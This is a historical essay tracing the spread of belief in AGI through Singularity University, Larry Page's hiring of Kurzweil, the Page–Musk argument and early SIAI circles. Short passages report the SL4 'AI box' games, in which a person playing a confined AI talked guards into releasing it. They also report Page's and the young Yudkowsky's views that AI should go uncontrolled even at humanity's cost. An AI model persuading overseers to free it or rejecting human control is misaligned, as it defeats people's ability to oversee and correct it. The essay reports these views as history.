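| Son | His own comparison of transistors and brain cells | About 1990 by his account, 2010 in public | Strong for the belief, weak for any debt to Kurzweil | None known |
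| Gates | Unknown; he praised Kurzweil's forecasting | 2005 | Weak: a blurb | None known in 2005; he shared Musk's concern by 2015 |
| Hassabis | Chess, games and neuroscience; perhaps Legg for the timing | From 1988; 2009 for Legg | Strong for his interest in AI, weak for the timing | Not at first; yes by 2010 |
| Musk | Hassabis's warning, then Bostrom's book | 2012, then 2014 | Fairly strong: two matching accounts, an investment and a public statement | At one remove in 2012, directly by 2014 |
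| Altman | The single-algorithm theory he met at Stanford, then Bostrom's book | By 2005 as he recalls it; blog posts of 2014 and 2015 | Fairly strong for 2015, moderate for Stanford | Yes by February 2015 |

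## Singularity University

In 2008 Kurzweil and the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis set up Singularity University, a training organization at NASA's Ames Research Center in Mountain View, California, close to Google's headquarters. It had no accreditation, tests or undergraduates, but it had some funding from Google and a steady supply of executives. This made it the obvious candidate if any institution was going to turn Kurzweil's readers into people who build or fund AGI.

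### From a book to a campus

The idea for the school came from *The Singularity Is Near*. Diamandis read the book while trekking in Chile, according to Mail & Guardian's *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012). He passed it on to Bob Richards, with whom he had launched the International Space University, a summer programme, in 1987. Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009) reports that the two first thought of adding Kurzweil's ideas to the space programme, then decided there was enough material for a separate university. Diamandis took the plan to Kurzweil in late 2007. In this account, the idea did not come from SIAI.

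About 50 people from the Bay Area, including Google co-founder Larry Page, attended the founding conference at Ames on 20 September 2008. In a slide briefing, Ismail (2012), the school's first executive director, quotes Page as telling the attendees that almost nobody works on anything that can change the world, and that people need training in how to do so. In the quotation, Page calls technology the way to change the world but doesn't mention AI.

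In February 2009 NASA (2009) announced that it would lease the school space at Ames. The press release named the centre's director, Pete Worden, as one of the founders, but NASA later clarified that he had hosted the conference and offered suggestions, and that no NASA employee at Ames had a financial interest in the school. NASA was the school's landlord, although news reports often made it sound like a backer.

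Google helped fund Singularity University. The launch announcement, published by SpaceRef as *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus*, called Google the first "Corporate Founder". In *Founding of the Singularity University* (Huffington Post, 2009), Diamandis also listed the investment firm ePlanet Ventures and twelve individual associate founders, including Georges Harik, an early Google engineer. Vance reported in *Merely Human?* (New York Times, June 2010) that Google had donated more than $250,000 and that some of its earliest employees had given $100,000 each.

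Google's $250,000 contribution was tiny for the company, which took in that much about every five and a half minutes in 2009. Google might have given the money because it believed Kurzweil's forecast, or because it wanted to meet some clever graduates. The personal gifts are slightly better evidence of belief, since the donors spent their own money, but early Google shareholders were rich enough to give out of curiosity.

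### What the students heard

The first graduate programme, in the summer of 2009, brought 40 students from 13 countries to Ames for nine weeks. They paid $25,000 each unless they had one of about two dozen scholarships. Popular Science reports about 1,200 applicants. Vance reports more than 1,600, and gives 1,200 as the figure for the following year, when the class grew to 80. By either count, the school accepted at most one applicant in 30 in 2009.

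The course began with ten hours of lectures a day. In one four-hour stretch of the first week, students heard Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, discuss its origins, then Ralph Merkle explain the basics of nanotechnology and the astronaut Dan Barry discuss risky scenarios in space exploration. They also watched *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil.

After the lectures the students split into specialized tracks. Popular Science's reporter sat in on a forecasting workshop, where the hedge-fund manager Melanie Swan predicted a full simulation of a human brain by 2018 and thought people might be able to back up their minds even earlier. The students nodded and typed notes. A simulation that worked like a brain would be human-level AI, eleven years before Kurzweil's date of 2029.

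Teams spent the last three weeks designing projects that could affect a billion people within ten years, and every final presentation included an exponential curve. Each project had to start from existing technology, which ruled out anything resembling AGI. One team wanted to print concrete houses. Another built a phone app for renting out idle cars, and its company, Getaround, became the school's favourite success story.

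The executive courses packed similar material into a few days. At a nine-day course in the spring of 2010, which Vance attended, participants test-drove electric cars and took a genetic test on the fourth day. Barry lectured on the falling cost of robots and described one at his home that could collect a pizza from the delivery driver about a third of the time. The biologist Andrew Hessel predicted that building a bacterium would be a junior-high project within ten years. Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, took part through a remote-controlled robot with a screen for a head, whose whirring was annoying everyone by the sixth day.

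Speakers on at least one course predicted human-level AI outright. In early 2012 the school held a three-day event at Fox Studios in Los Angeles, where Kurzweil appeared as a hologram and said that the Singularity was less than 20 years away. He must have meant human-level AI, because he said he had made the forecast in 1999 and that it covered 30 years. Diamandis later asked the scientists there for their best predictions for the next five to twenty years. Sebastian Thrun, the head of Google's secret research laboratory, Google X, answered that AI's abilities would become indistinguishable from those of humans. Thrun was a prominent AI researcher, so the executives in the room had reason to take this seriously. But they also heard the geneticist Craig Venter talk about fuel from algae and a neuroscientist talk about lie detectors that would work retrospectively, and they had no obvious way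 to tell which forecasts deserved more trust.

The idea that technologies improve exponentially ran through all of this teaching, but it is only the first premise of Kurzweil's argument. The others concern the brain's computing power and where the software will come from. An insurance executive can accept that sequencing a genome will get cheaper every year without having an opinion on whether a machine will match human intelligence.

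The school's own materials emphasize the general lesson. AI and robotics shared one of the twelve graduate tracks in Ismail's briefing, and the executive programme promised to show where technologies would be "within the next 3 to 10 years". In 2012, that period extended only to 2022, seven years before Kurzweil's 2029 date for AGI, so a lecturer who kept to it would not have reached AGI.

Diamandis described the school differently once AGI had become fashionable. His 2009 article in the Huffington Post covers the lecturers, the students and thinking "exponentially", but doesn't mention AI. Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, which he wrote in 2026, praises Kurzweil's 2029 forecast at length and says the two men built the school to prepare humanity for the future Kurzweil saw coming. Diamandis also used the newsletter to advertise his new book, offering an afternoon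 with Kurzweil to readers who bought 100 copies. The 2009 article is much better evidence of what he was offering students at the time.

### Was it about the Singularity at all?

Joshua Fox, who had followed SIAI since 2005, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* (2013) that Singularity University's activities had little to do with the Singularity, even under Kurzweil's definition. Kurzweil writes about a time around the 2040s when technology has changed the human condition beyond recognition, but the school mostly dealt with the next generation of gadgets, a focus Yudkowsky called "technoyay".

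Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of SIAI, objected in the comments. He was sure the school's own people would contest the claim, because Kurzweil uses "Singularity" to mean the whole process of accelerating change up to the point where the world is transformed. On that definition, a school that helps people contribute to the process, or at least benefit from it, is doing Singularity work. Muehlhauser had little reason to flatter the school, which had recently bought SIAI's conference and the "Singularity" name.

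Kurzweil had already said much the same to Popular Science. When asked how the Singularity mattered in the present, he bristled and said that his book "isn't just talking about 2045".

Fox answered that Kurzweil has a lot to say about the point where change becomes blindingly fast, and that the school concentrated on the slow stage before it. He then partly conceded, since he saw no sense in arguing about words. If "Singularity" could now mean accelerating change in general, the school was doing Singularity work. He also admitted that people at SIAI had influenced his opinion.

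Fox was right about the emphasis, since printed concrete houses do little to bring about the singularity that Kurzweil predicts for the 2040s. But he overstated his case, because students did hear about simulated brains and human-level AI, sometimes from Kurzweil himself. Two years later, a podcaster who calls himself Socrates and runs a website about the singularity agreed with Fox, though he was more sympathetic to the school. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Socrates (2015) argued at a meetup that the school had organized in the Netherlands that Singularity University "is not about the singularity and is not even a university".

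Muehlhauser's defence works only by widening the term "Singularity" to include all accelerating technology. Under that definition, a person can spend ten weeks studying the Singularity and leave with no view about AGI.

### The turn to executives

The school's finances favoured executives from the start. The table shows estimated revenue from three courses, assuming that everyone without a scholarship paid full price. The last row comes from Singularity University's *April 2026 Cohort*, which gives an average class size of 100.

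| Course | Price | Paying participants | Total fees | Fees per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate, summer 2009 | $25,000 | About 16 | $400,000 | $6,300 |
| Executive, spring 2010 | $15,000 | About 30 | $450,000 | $50,000 |
| Executive, April 2026 | $15,900 | About 100 | $1.6 million | $318,000 |

Executives in 2010 paid roughly as much for nine days as the graduate students had paid for nine weeks. Unlike the executive programme, which relied mostly on paying customers, the graduate programme needed sponsors to survive. By December 2012, the school's corporate partners also included Cisco, GE, Genentech and Nokia (Singularity University, 2012). The school later reorganized as a California benefit corporation, a company that may earn profits but commits to a public good.

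In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the school had lost its funding from Google and laid off 14 people. The chief executive, Rob Nail, disputed this in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018). He wrote that the school had decided months earlier to postpone and redesign the graduate programme, and that this decision led Google to reduce its support for the programme and the school to lay off staff. He added that Google was still supporting another of the school's initiatives. The two accounts differ on the causes, but in both Google was paying less for the programme, which it had helped to start.

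The same article covered accusations of misconduct. Nail replied that many of them dated from before the organization's restructuring and involved people who had since left, and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices compliant. His reply may answer a complaint about discrimination, but some of the accusations were more serious. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* quotes a November 2019 Bloomberg report that also mentions allegations of sexual assault and embezzlement. Nail was leaving after eight years, the school planned more job cuts, and Bloomberg described an "extended decline" in which it had lost an annual grant from Google.

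The school survived as a seller of executive education. Singularity University now says it has more than 15,000 alumni from over 100 countries. Its five-day course in April 2026 took place at a hotel in Mountain View. A sample agenda from an earlier class opens with "Intro to Exponentials", and five of its session titles mention AI, including one on policy and one on building automated systems that treat people fairly. No session title mentions AGI or the Singularity, though lecturers may have discussed them. The omission is odd for a school with this name, at a time when the heads of AI companies were using both words in public.

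### Its effect on belief

Hardly anyone connected with the school is known to have later founded or funded an AGI laboratory. The best candidates are Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who both attended the 2012 event in Los Angeles and helped fund OpenAI when it started in 2015. Musk was one of the eminent guests, but his alarm about AGI came from Hassabis at around the same time. Hoffman was in the audience and could have learned something from Kurzweil or Thrun. But he had worked at PayPal with Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, so he could have heard about AGI without attending the three-day course.

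Among the lecturers, Thrun came closest to founding an AGI laboratory, because Google's deep learning group, Google Brain, began inside Google X. He had worked on AI long before the school existed, so if either influenced the other, he influenced the students.

David Dalrymple, who joined the graduate class of 2010 at the age of 18, later directed a British government programme that funds research on AI safety. Vance reports that Kurzweil had mentored him since he was eight. Kurzweil may well have shaped his views, but the school could not have introduced him to the subject, because the mentoring began ten years before he enrolled.

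Some people joined with no attachment to Kurzweil. Ismail, the executive director, told Popular Science in 2009 that he hadn't read any of Kurzweil's books. Most of the executives Vance met in 2010 cared less about living forever than about their next venture or investment. One of them, Robin Tedder, a Scottish baron with a vineyard in Australia, had found the school through an investor newsletter and paid the fee because he didn't think it was a hoax. He valued the networking most, and over 70 percent of the school's more recent customers say that meeting the other participants was their favourite part of the week.

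Most of those customers work outside the technology industry. According to Singularity University, 21 percent come from finance, 16 percent from manufacturing and 13 percent from technology. The school is therefore unlikely to be a source of AI researchers' belief in AGI, especially since they already had better information about AI than a week of lectures could give them.

Of the five claims about AGI, the school did most to spread the third, that it would transform the world, and the fourth, that it would be good for people. It taught both in a form that barely depended on AGI, saying that technology in general would upend every industry and bring about what Diamandis called "abundance" in the title of his 2012 book. Managers, investors and officials who absorbed this were probably easier to persuade when people later sought money to build AGI. The school also made the first two claims,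 that AGI is possible and near, more respectable among such people, because they heard them from inventors and a Google executive on a NASA campus or a film studio's lot. There is little sign that it spread the fifth, that AGI is worth staking money or a career on, and its students staked theirs on car sharing and 3D-printed houses instead.

The school's name may have spread the idea of AGI further than its lectures did. Science|Business' *The Singularity University is launched with backing from NASA and Google* (February 2009) said that the school would prepare scientists for an era when machines become smarter than people. A reader who had not seen the timetable could reasonably conclude from Google's backing that the company expected such machines, although it had donated only as much as it earned in minutes.

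## Larry Page and the hiring of Kurzweil at Google

Larry Page had already been saying for twelve years that he wanted to build artificial intelligence when Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012, although the hire made it look as if the company had adopted Kurzweil's beliefs. Page had founded Google with Sergey Brin in 1998 and was running it when Kurzweil arrived.

### What Page said before 2012

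In 2000 an interviewer asked Page what he saw himself doing in ten or twenty years. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," he answered in Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. Page thought a perfect search engine would obviously be AI, since it would understand everything on the web and could answer any question. He added that Google was "nowhere near doing that now" but could get closer step by step. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was 'nowhere near' the ultimate search*, dates the interview to October 2000, when SIAI was less than a year old.

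Other leaders at Google had the same idea. In the talk *Envisioning the Future for Google* (Stanford eCorner, 2002), one of them argues that a company able to answer any question can do "basically anything". The transcript is garbled, but the speaker seems to call Google's mission "AI-complete", a computer science term for a problem as hard as building human-level AI. That July, Willison's *The mind of God* (2002) quoted an interview in which Brin said that the perfect search engine "would be the mind of God". According to Language Log, Craig Silverstein, Google's technology director, wanted computers to be as smart as a reference librarian. A program that could do everything a librarian does would be most of the way to AGI, though the goal sounds more modest.

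Page's most quoted remark about AI, and the least certain, comes from a party around 2002, where the journalist Kevin Kelly asked him what the point was of yet another free search engine. Page replied, "Oh, we're really making an AI." Kelly told the story in Wired in 2014, in a passage reproduced in Afflictor's *Oh, We're Really Making An AI*, and concluded that Google was using search to improve its AI rather than the other way round. Kelly's recollection of a party twelve years earlier is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Page had said on the record in 2000.

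By 2005 the idea had spread among Google's staff. The historian George Dyson gave a talk at the company that year, when it was scanning whole libraries. One of his hosts told him the books weren't for people: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI" (Dyson 2005, *Turing's Cathedral*). Kurzweil had predicted in 2001 that people would have computers read all of the world's literature, and *The Singularity Is Near* had come out a month before Dyson's essay. The host may have read Kurzweil, but anyone who already thought of AI as a perfect search engine would have wanted it to read books as well as web pages.

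Page spoke about AI again at a Google conference in London in May 2006. Battelle (2006) reported in *When You're Worth More Than Ten Billion…* that Page said computer scientists would call the ultimate search engine artificial intelligence. Page thought search was only about 5 percent of the way there. It isn't clear whether he gave a date, and two accounts based on the same blog post differ. According to the summary in Rough Type's *Inside the Google mind*, he refused to predict one, but Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who had once employed Shane Legg, understood him to mean that AI might be only a few years away.

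Page made his fullest argument about AI in a February 2007 lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Modha (2007), in *Google and AI*, noted the main claim, that AI would take "a lot of computation" and few clever algorithms. James Bowery (2007), in *Google Founder*, transcribed more of the lecture from a video. Page said that human DNA takes up about 600 megabytes when compressed, less than Windows or Linux, including the instructions for starting up a brain. He inferred that the brain's programs probably aren't very complicated and that most of the work must be in running them. He also said that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence" on a large scale, and that it was not as far off as people think.

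This statement sounds the most like Kurzweil, who also argues from the small size of the genome that the brain's design must be manageable. But the difference between their figures suggests that Page didn't copy it from him. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes uncompressed. Page's figure of 600 megabytes is only a fifth less than that, whereas Kurzweil's figure after compression is about 50. A programmer who knew the length of the genome could have quickly worked out Page's version.

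Matt Mahoney, who replied to Bowery's transcript, agreed with Page and roughly estimated what brute force could achieve. Suppose a program judges whether a sentence makes sense by searching a store of text for the same sequence of words. With one gigabyte of text, it will rarely find a match longer than about three words, and with ten terabytes, about five. Ten thousand times more text adds only two words, so lookup alone was never going to be enough. Page was right that AI would need a lot of computation, but it also needed some clever algorithms to make use of that computation.

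### How seriously Google took it

Page may have believed all this without Google doing much about it. When Goertzel gave a talk at Google in May 2007, Peter Norvig, the director of research, introduced him with a story, which Goertzel retells from memory in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007). Page had told Norvig he was hearing a lot about "this Strong AI stuff" and asked whether Google shouldn't be doing something about it. Norvig went back to his desk and found that the company's planning software didn't go far enough into the future, so he changed it to let him enter "Human-level intelligence" for 2030. Within an hour, someone had added the Macintosh version, scheduled for 90 days later.

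"Strong AI" is the term Kurzweil prefers, and 2030 is a year after the date he predicted for it. If the conversation took place as Norvig told it, Page had heard about AGI from somewhere, and Kurzweil's book was the best-known source at the time. But the philosopher John Searle coined "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, and many AI researchers used the term. Norvig was also joking, so his choice of words may not be reliable evidence.

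Goertzel concluded that Google was making no serious effort at AGI. One of his readers objected that, according to leaked internal papers, the company wanted to have the world's top AI laboratory. Goertzel answered that in practice this meant narrow AI. He said Google hired great programmers and gave them data, but he thought AGI needed people who thought deeply about how minds work. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would buy one rather than build it. Seven years later Google bought the company that his former employee Legg had co-founded. He was less accurate about the method, since good programming and enormous amounts of data turned out to be much of what was needed.

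So almost all the evidence for Page's belief before 2011 is what he said, and saying it was useful to a company that wanted to recruit people with doctorates in AI. But he said much the same thing for seven years, starting when Google was small and AI was unfashionable, which is some reason to think he meant it.

### The hiring

Robert Hof reported in MIT Technology Review in April 2013 that Kurzweil's move to Google began with a meeting with Page in July 2012. Page had read a draft of Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind*, and they met to discuss it. Kurzweil told Page that he wanted to start a company to build a computer that understood language. Page replied that Google would find it hard to share its data and computers with an outside company, and suggested that he do the work at Google instead. In Hof's interview *How Ray Kurzweil plans to revolutionize search at Google* (2013), Kurzweil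 said he joined a large company that he hadn't founded because only Google had the computing and engineering resources he needed. He and Page already knew each other, since Google had helped to fund Singularity University.

Kurzweil announced the job on Friday 14 December 2012. He started the following Monday, according to AFP's *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012). He said he wanted to help turn the next decade's "unrealistic" visions into reality. Many people at Google hold the rank of director of engineering, but The Next Web's *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning* (2012) described him as the company's "new Director of Engineering". Many other reports used similar words, so readers could easily think he was in charge of Google's engineers.

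His task was much narrower than the headlines suggested. Speech Technology's *Speech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Google* quotes him as planning to enable computers to understand ordinary language, and to use that understanding in search and question answering. Search engines at the time mostly treated a page as an unordered collection of words. In *Q&A* (2013), an interview from his second month in the job, he said he wanted Google's software to read billions of web pages and books and understand them, at least on some level. That was close to what Page had described in 2000.

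Norvig, explaining the decision for Google, cited Kurzweil's work on character recognition, speech recognition and machine learning, and the reading machine that the musician Stevie Wonder used. He also praised Kurzweil's "ambitious, long-term thinking" and his approach to solving problems. His statement did not mention the Singularity, AGI or 2029. Norvig had disputed Kurzweil's claims of acceleration at the 2007 Singularity Summit, so he could value Kurzweil's engineering without accepting his forecasts. A company's statement about a new employee is bound to be polite, and Norvig might have left out the forecasts to avoid embarrassment. But Page, who made the offer, had read the book and knew what Kurzweil believed.

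*How Ray Kurzweil will help Google make the ultimate AI brain* (2013), a Wired article, argued that Kurzweil's appointment shouldn't have surprised anyone, because Google had always been an AI company. Others saw it as a change of direction. *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (Dowd, 2014), a New York Times column, described Kurzweil as "running a Manhattan project" to match human intelligence by 2029.

### Kurzweil's team, Google Brain and DeepMind

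Kurzweil ran a team of a few dozen people who worked on language. Its most widely used product was a new version of Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers to an email. Other researchers at Google had built the original. In 2017 Matthew Henderson, Kurzweil and several colleagues described a faster method. One neural network turns the incoming message into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each possible answer. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the answers with the highest totals are the best candidates. During training, the networks learn to give high totals to pairs of messages and answers that people really wrote, and low totals to mismatched pairs. Google could prepare the lists for common answers in advance, which saved most of the computation.

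The team used the same approach in Talk to Books, which Google released in 2018. People typed a question, and the program searched more than 100,000 books for sentences that might answer it, even if they shared no words with the question. This was good research and close to what Kurzweil had promised. But the program relied on ordinary neural networks trained on examples, not on a copy of the neocortex, and it was a long way from AGI. Google closed Talk to Books in 2023.

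Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, was more important. It began in 2011, the year before Kurzweil arrived, and its early networks improved speech recognition on Android phones. In 2017 researchers from Brain and other parts of Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Google also spent heavily on outside researchers. Metz and colleagues report that it won an auction for Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students with a bid of $44 million, and that it bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014. *Ray Kurzweil Talks Google's Big Plans For Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2014 post by Nerval's Lobster, gives the DeepMind price as $400 million.

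In 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, and the combined laboratory builds Gemini, the company's main AI model. Kurzweil stayed at Google, but by the time his 2024 book came out his title was "principal researcher and AI visionary", which sounds more like an adviser's post than a manager's. In May 2026 Hassabis announced on stage, on Google's behalf, that the singularity was approaching.

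If Page had not hired Kurzweil, Google would have lacked a few language features but would still have had Brain, Hinton and DeepMind. Kurzweil probably did more for AGI at Google through a book he published in 1999 than through his job there. Legg got his forecast from that book and brought it to Google when the company bought DeepMind.

### The quarrel with Elon Musk

Page's opinion of what AGI would do to people is known mostly from an argument he had with Elon Musk, a close friend. According to Metz and colleagues, it took place in July 2015, at a party for Musk's 44th birthday in California's Napa Valley. After dinner, the two discussed whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it, while other guests moved closer to hear. In the utopia Page described, people would merge with intelligent machines, and one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would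 win. Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed. Page eventually called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life.

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party in 2013, but 2015 has better support. Metz and colleagues interviewed two people who attended the 2015 party, and *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk also gave 2015 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Page and Musk may also have argued about this more than once, so both dates could be right. A third date, 2017, appears in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, but that is the year the physicist Max Tegmark published an account of Page's side of the argument, and by then Page and Musk had stopped speaking.

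Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes this as a story he has told often. It can't be the whole explanation if the argument took place in July 2015, because Sam Altman had already emailed Musk in May about developing AI before Google did. The quarrel may still have made Musk more determined. A few weeks after the party, he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, which led to the founding of OpenAI.

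The witnesses disagree about how far Page went. According to Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos, and that if people let digital minds go free and didn't try to stop or enslave them, the outcome would almost certainly be good. He also thought life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form, and he worried that fear of AI would delay all this. Musk kept asking him why he was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about.

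Musk's own account of Page is harsher. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testifies that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. Tegmark, by contrast, describes Page as expecting a good future. Musk was asking for more than $150 billion in damages and had a strong reason to make Page, his opponents' rival, sound frightening. Tegmark isn't neutral either, since he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, but he had no lawsuit to win and gives Page's reasons at some length.

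In all these accounts, Page shares much of what alarms other people about AGI: he expects machines to surpass humans and thinks humans may not stay in charge. He disagrees that this would be bad, so better evidence that AGI is hard to control would not have changed his mind. His argument is weak where it assumes that "the best" would win a competition for resources. The winners would be the minds best at acquiring resources, and nothing guarantees that they would be wise, kind or even conscious.

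Page did accept some restraint. The oversight board that DeepMind's founders had demanded first met in August 2015, at Musk's company SpaceX. But Google had to accept the board to buy DeepMind, so its agreement is weak evidence that Page thought the board was necessary.

### Did the belief come from Kurzweil?

Page's father, Carl Page, taught computer science and artificial intelligence at Michigan State University, and the Academy of Achievement describes a family home full of early personal computers and scientific magazines. In 2004, Playboy introduced Larry Page as the son of a pioneer in the field. He was about 17 when Kurzweil published his first book, and he must have heard of thinking machines long before then. His work later led him back to the subject, because a search engine that always gives the right answer has to understand the question. His upbringing and his work are enough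 to explain why Page thought AGI was possible and worth working on, which makes them a good example of Mackie's Y.

Kurzweil could have had more influence on when Page expected AI. In 2000 Page thought Google was nowhere near AI, and in 2007 he told an audience of scientists that it was closer than people supposed. *The Singularity Is Near* came out between those dates, and in Norvig's story Page heard about strong AI at about that time. But Google had also grown from a start-up into a company with more than 10,000 employees and one of the largest collections of computers in the world. Page thought AI was mainly a matter of computation, so the growth of Google's data centres alone could have made him more hopeful. He did not mention Kurzweil or give a date in any of his early statements, and the date is the most distinctive part of Kurzweil's forecast.

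The argument with Musk can't settle this, because both possible dates are after Kurzweil joined Google. The merger of people and machines that Page described by the fire pit is Kurzweil's favourite idea, and by then the two men had been discussing AI for at least some months. The rest of what Page said sounds less like Kurzweil, who wants people themselves to become the superior minds, whereas Page seems to have been willing to let other minds win. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described intelligent machines as humanity's children in *Mind Children* in 1988, and the AI researcher Richard Sutton uses the same comparison today. Slashdot's summary also quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who has often heard AI researchers say over dinner that people should get out of the way. Page had spent his life among such researchers, starting with his father.

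Google probably hired Kurzweil because Page already believed in AGI. Since 2000, Page had been describing a machine that reads everything and answers any question, and in 2012 Kurzweil came to him with a plan for one. Kurzweil may have made him more confident about when AGI would arrive. The AI risk organizations seem to have had no part in forming Page's belief, since he was already talking about AI in the year SIAI began. When Musk argued to him in person that AI was cause for alarm, Page rejected the argument.

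## The shared beginnings of AI optimism and AI risk

SIAI's founders started it in July 2000 to build a machine smarter than people, not to warn about AI, and they thought they had to hurry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of AI, was 20 and had been urging people towards the Singularity for nearly four years. Before 2006, most of the people who feared human-level AI came from the same few mailing lists and meetings as the people who welcomed it, and some both feared and welcomed it.

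### Extropians, Foresight and SL4

The busiest of these lists belonged to the Extropians, a group that the philosopher Max More helped start in California in the late 1980s. They took their name from "extropy", by which they meant the opposite of entropy. They expected technology to bring very long lives, settlements in space and greater intelligence, and many of them strongly disliked government. The economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky all posted there.

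The Foresight Institute drew on much the same crowd. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky (2000) announced a design for a self-improving AI to the Extropians in May of that year. He signed the announcement as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of Foresight, and hoped to take a printout to Foresight's next gathering.

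Technophiles in these years were debating the dangers of other technologies well before they turned to AI. Yudkowsky describes a debate from 1997 or 1998 about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnological weapons in Read the Sequences' *Raised in Technophilia*, one of a series of essays he wrote in 2008 about his own mistakes. Some participants thought impenetrable walls of diamond-like material would make defense easy. Yudkowsky replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate, he had realized for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth might die out.

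They also disagreed about whether to predict the future or to make it. In a June 1999 thread about an Extropian conference, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals". The next year, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works towards it. This definition excluded people who merely expected the Singularity, whom Kurzweil's later definition included. It also excluded anyone who hoped to become the first superhuman and leave everyone else behind.

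Yudkowsky was confident that no group could keep the Singularity for itself. He argued that the forces involved would be so large that differences between humans wouldn't matter. He found this reassuring, but it implies that the makers' wishes might have as little influence on the machine as anyone else's, which is close to what he later feared.

In February 2000 a new mailing list, SL4, began for people who were used to such ideas. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked people by the strangest technology they could discuss calmly. Some members doubted Vinge's claim that a superhuman mind would talk its way out of confinement, so Yudkowsky offered to test it. He played an AI locked in a computer, and a volunteer who was sure they would never release it played the guard. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists three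 of these games, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the guard gave in each time. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and later lost two more games, so they are weak evidence of what a machine could do. But by 2002 people on SL4 were clearly taking the problem of control seriously.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky got his belief in the Singularity from Vernor Vinge. In a 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled reading a sentence in Vinge's *True Names* about the point where human history passes beyond our understanding. He decided on the spot that Vinge was right and that he would devote his life to the Singularity. Within months, in November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) told the Extropians about a web page he had written, "Staring Into The Singularity". There he proposed an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He was 17, and Kurzweil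 had not yet published the law of accelerating returns.

By 1997 he had an argument that building a superintelligence must be right, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of the 2008 essays. Suppose that life has a meaning with probability p, and that if it has none, every outcome is worth zero. Then the expected value of any act is

p × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

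He argued that if life has no meaning, it makes no difference what you do, so you can ignore that possibility and act as if life has meaning. People had failed for thousands of years to work out what the meaning is, so he thought they needed a superintelligence to find it. If someone objected that the machine might wipe out humanity, he answered that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right and the objector had no grounds for complaint.

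A mind could work out what is right and still not do it. Yudkowsky says he once assumed otherwise, believing that whatever people mean by "right" must compel every possible mind, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be moral.

When he learned that nanotechnology could kill everyone, he decided that AI had to come first, so that something wiser than people would be in charge when nanotechnological weapons arrived. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he put the chance of extinction by nanotechnology above 70 percent in 1999 and expected the catastrophe between 2003 and 2015. By his own account, until 2000 he wanted any superintelligence, built by whatever method looked likely to work. The "friendly AI" that the post says he wanted to rush was a later idea.

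*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), published on 1 January 2000, proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved abilities to do so again. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target but preferred 2005. Volunteers would write the core of the program as open-source software, and companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper. A nonprofit called the Singularity Institute would pay for the rest. If governments passed laws that hindered the project, it could move to Australia "or, if necessary, China".

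The plan also covered how to spread the belief. Yudkowsky wanted "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" and hoped that the cause would become popular with its millionaires. So the founder of the first AI risk organization set out to convince the technology industry that superhuman AI was possible, near and worth funding, at a time when he also thought it would be good. But he called the Singularity a powerful idea and suspected that someone else would spread it if his group didn't. His opinion at the time supports the view that AI optimism would have spread without him, and it carries more weight because he had every reason to think himself indispensable. It was also convenient, since it excused him from worrying about whether publicity would cause a panic.

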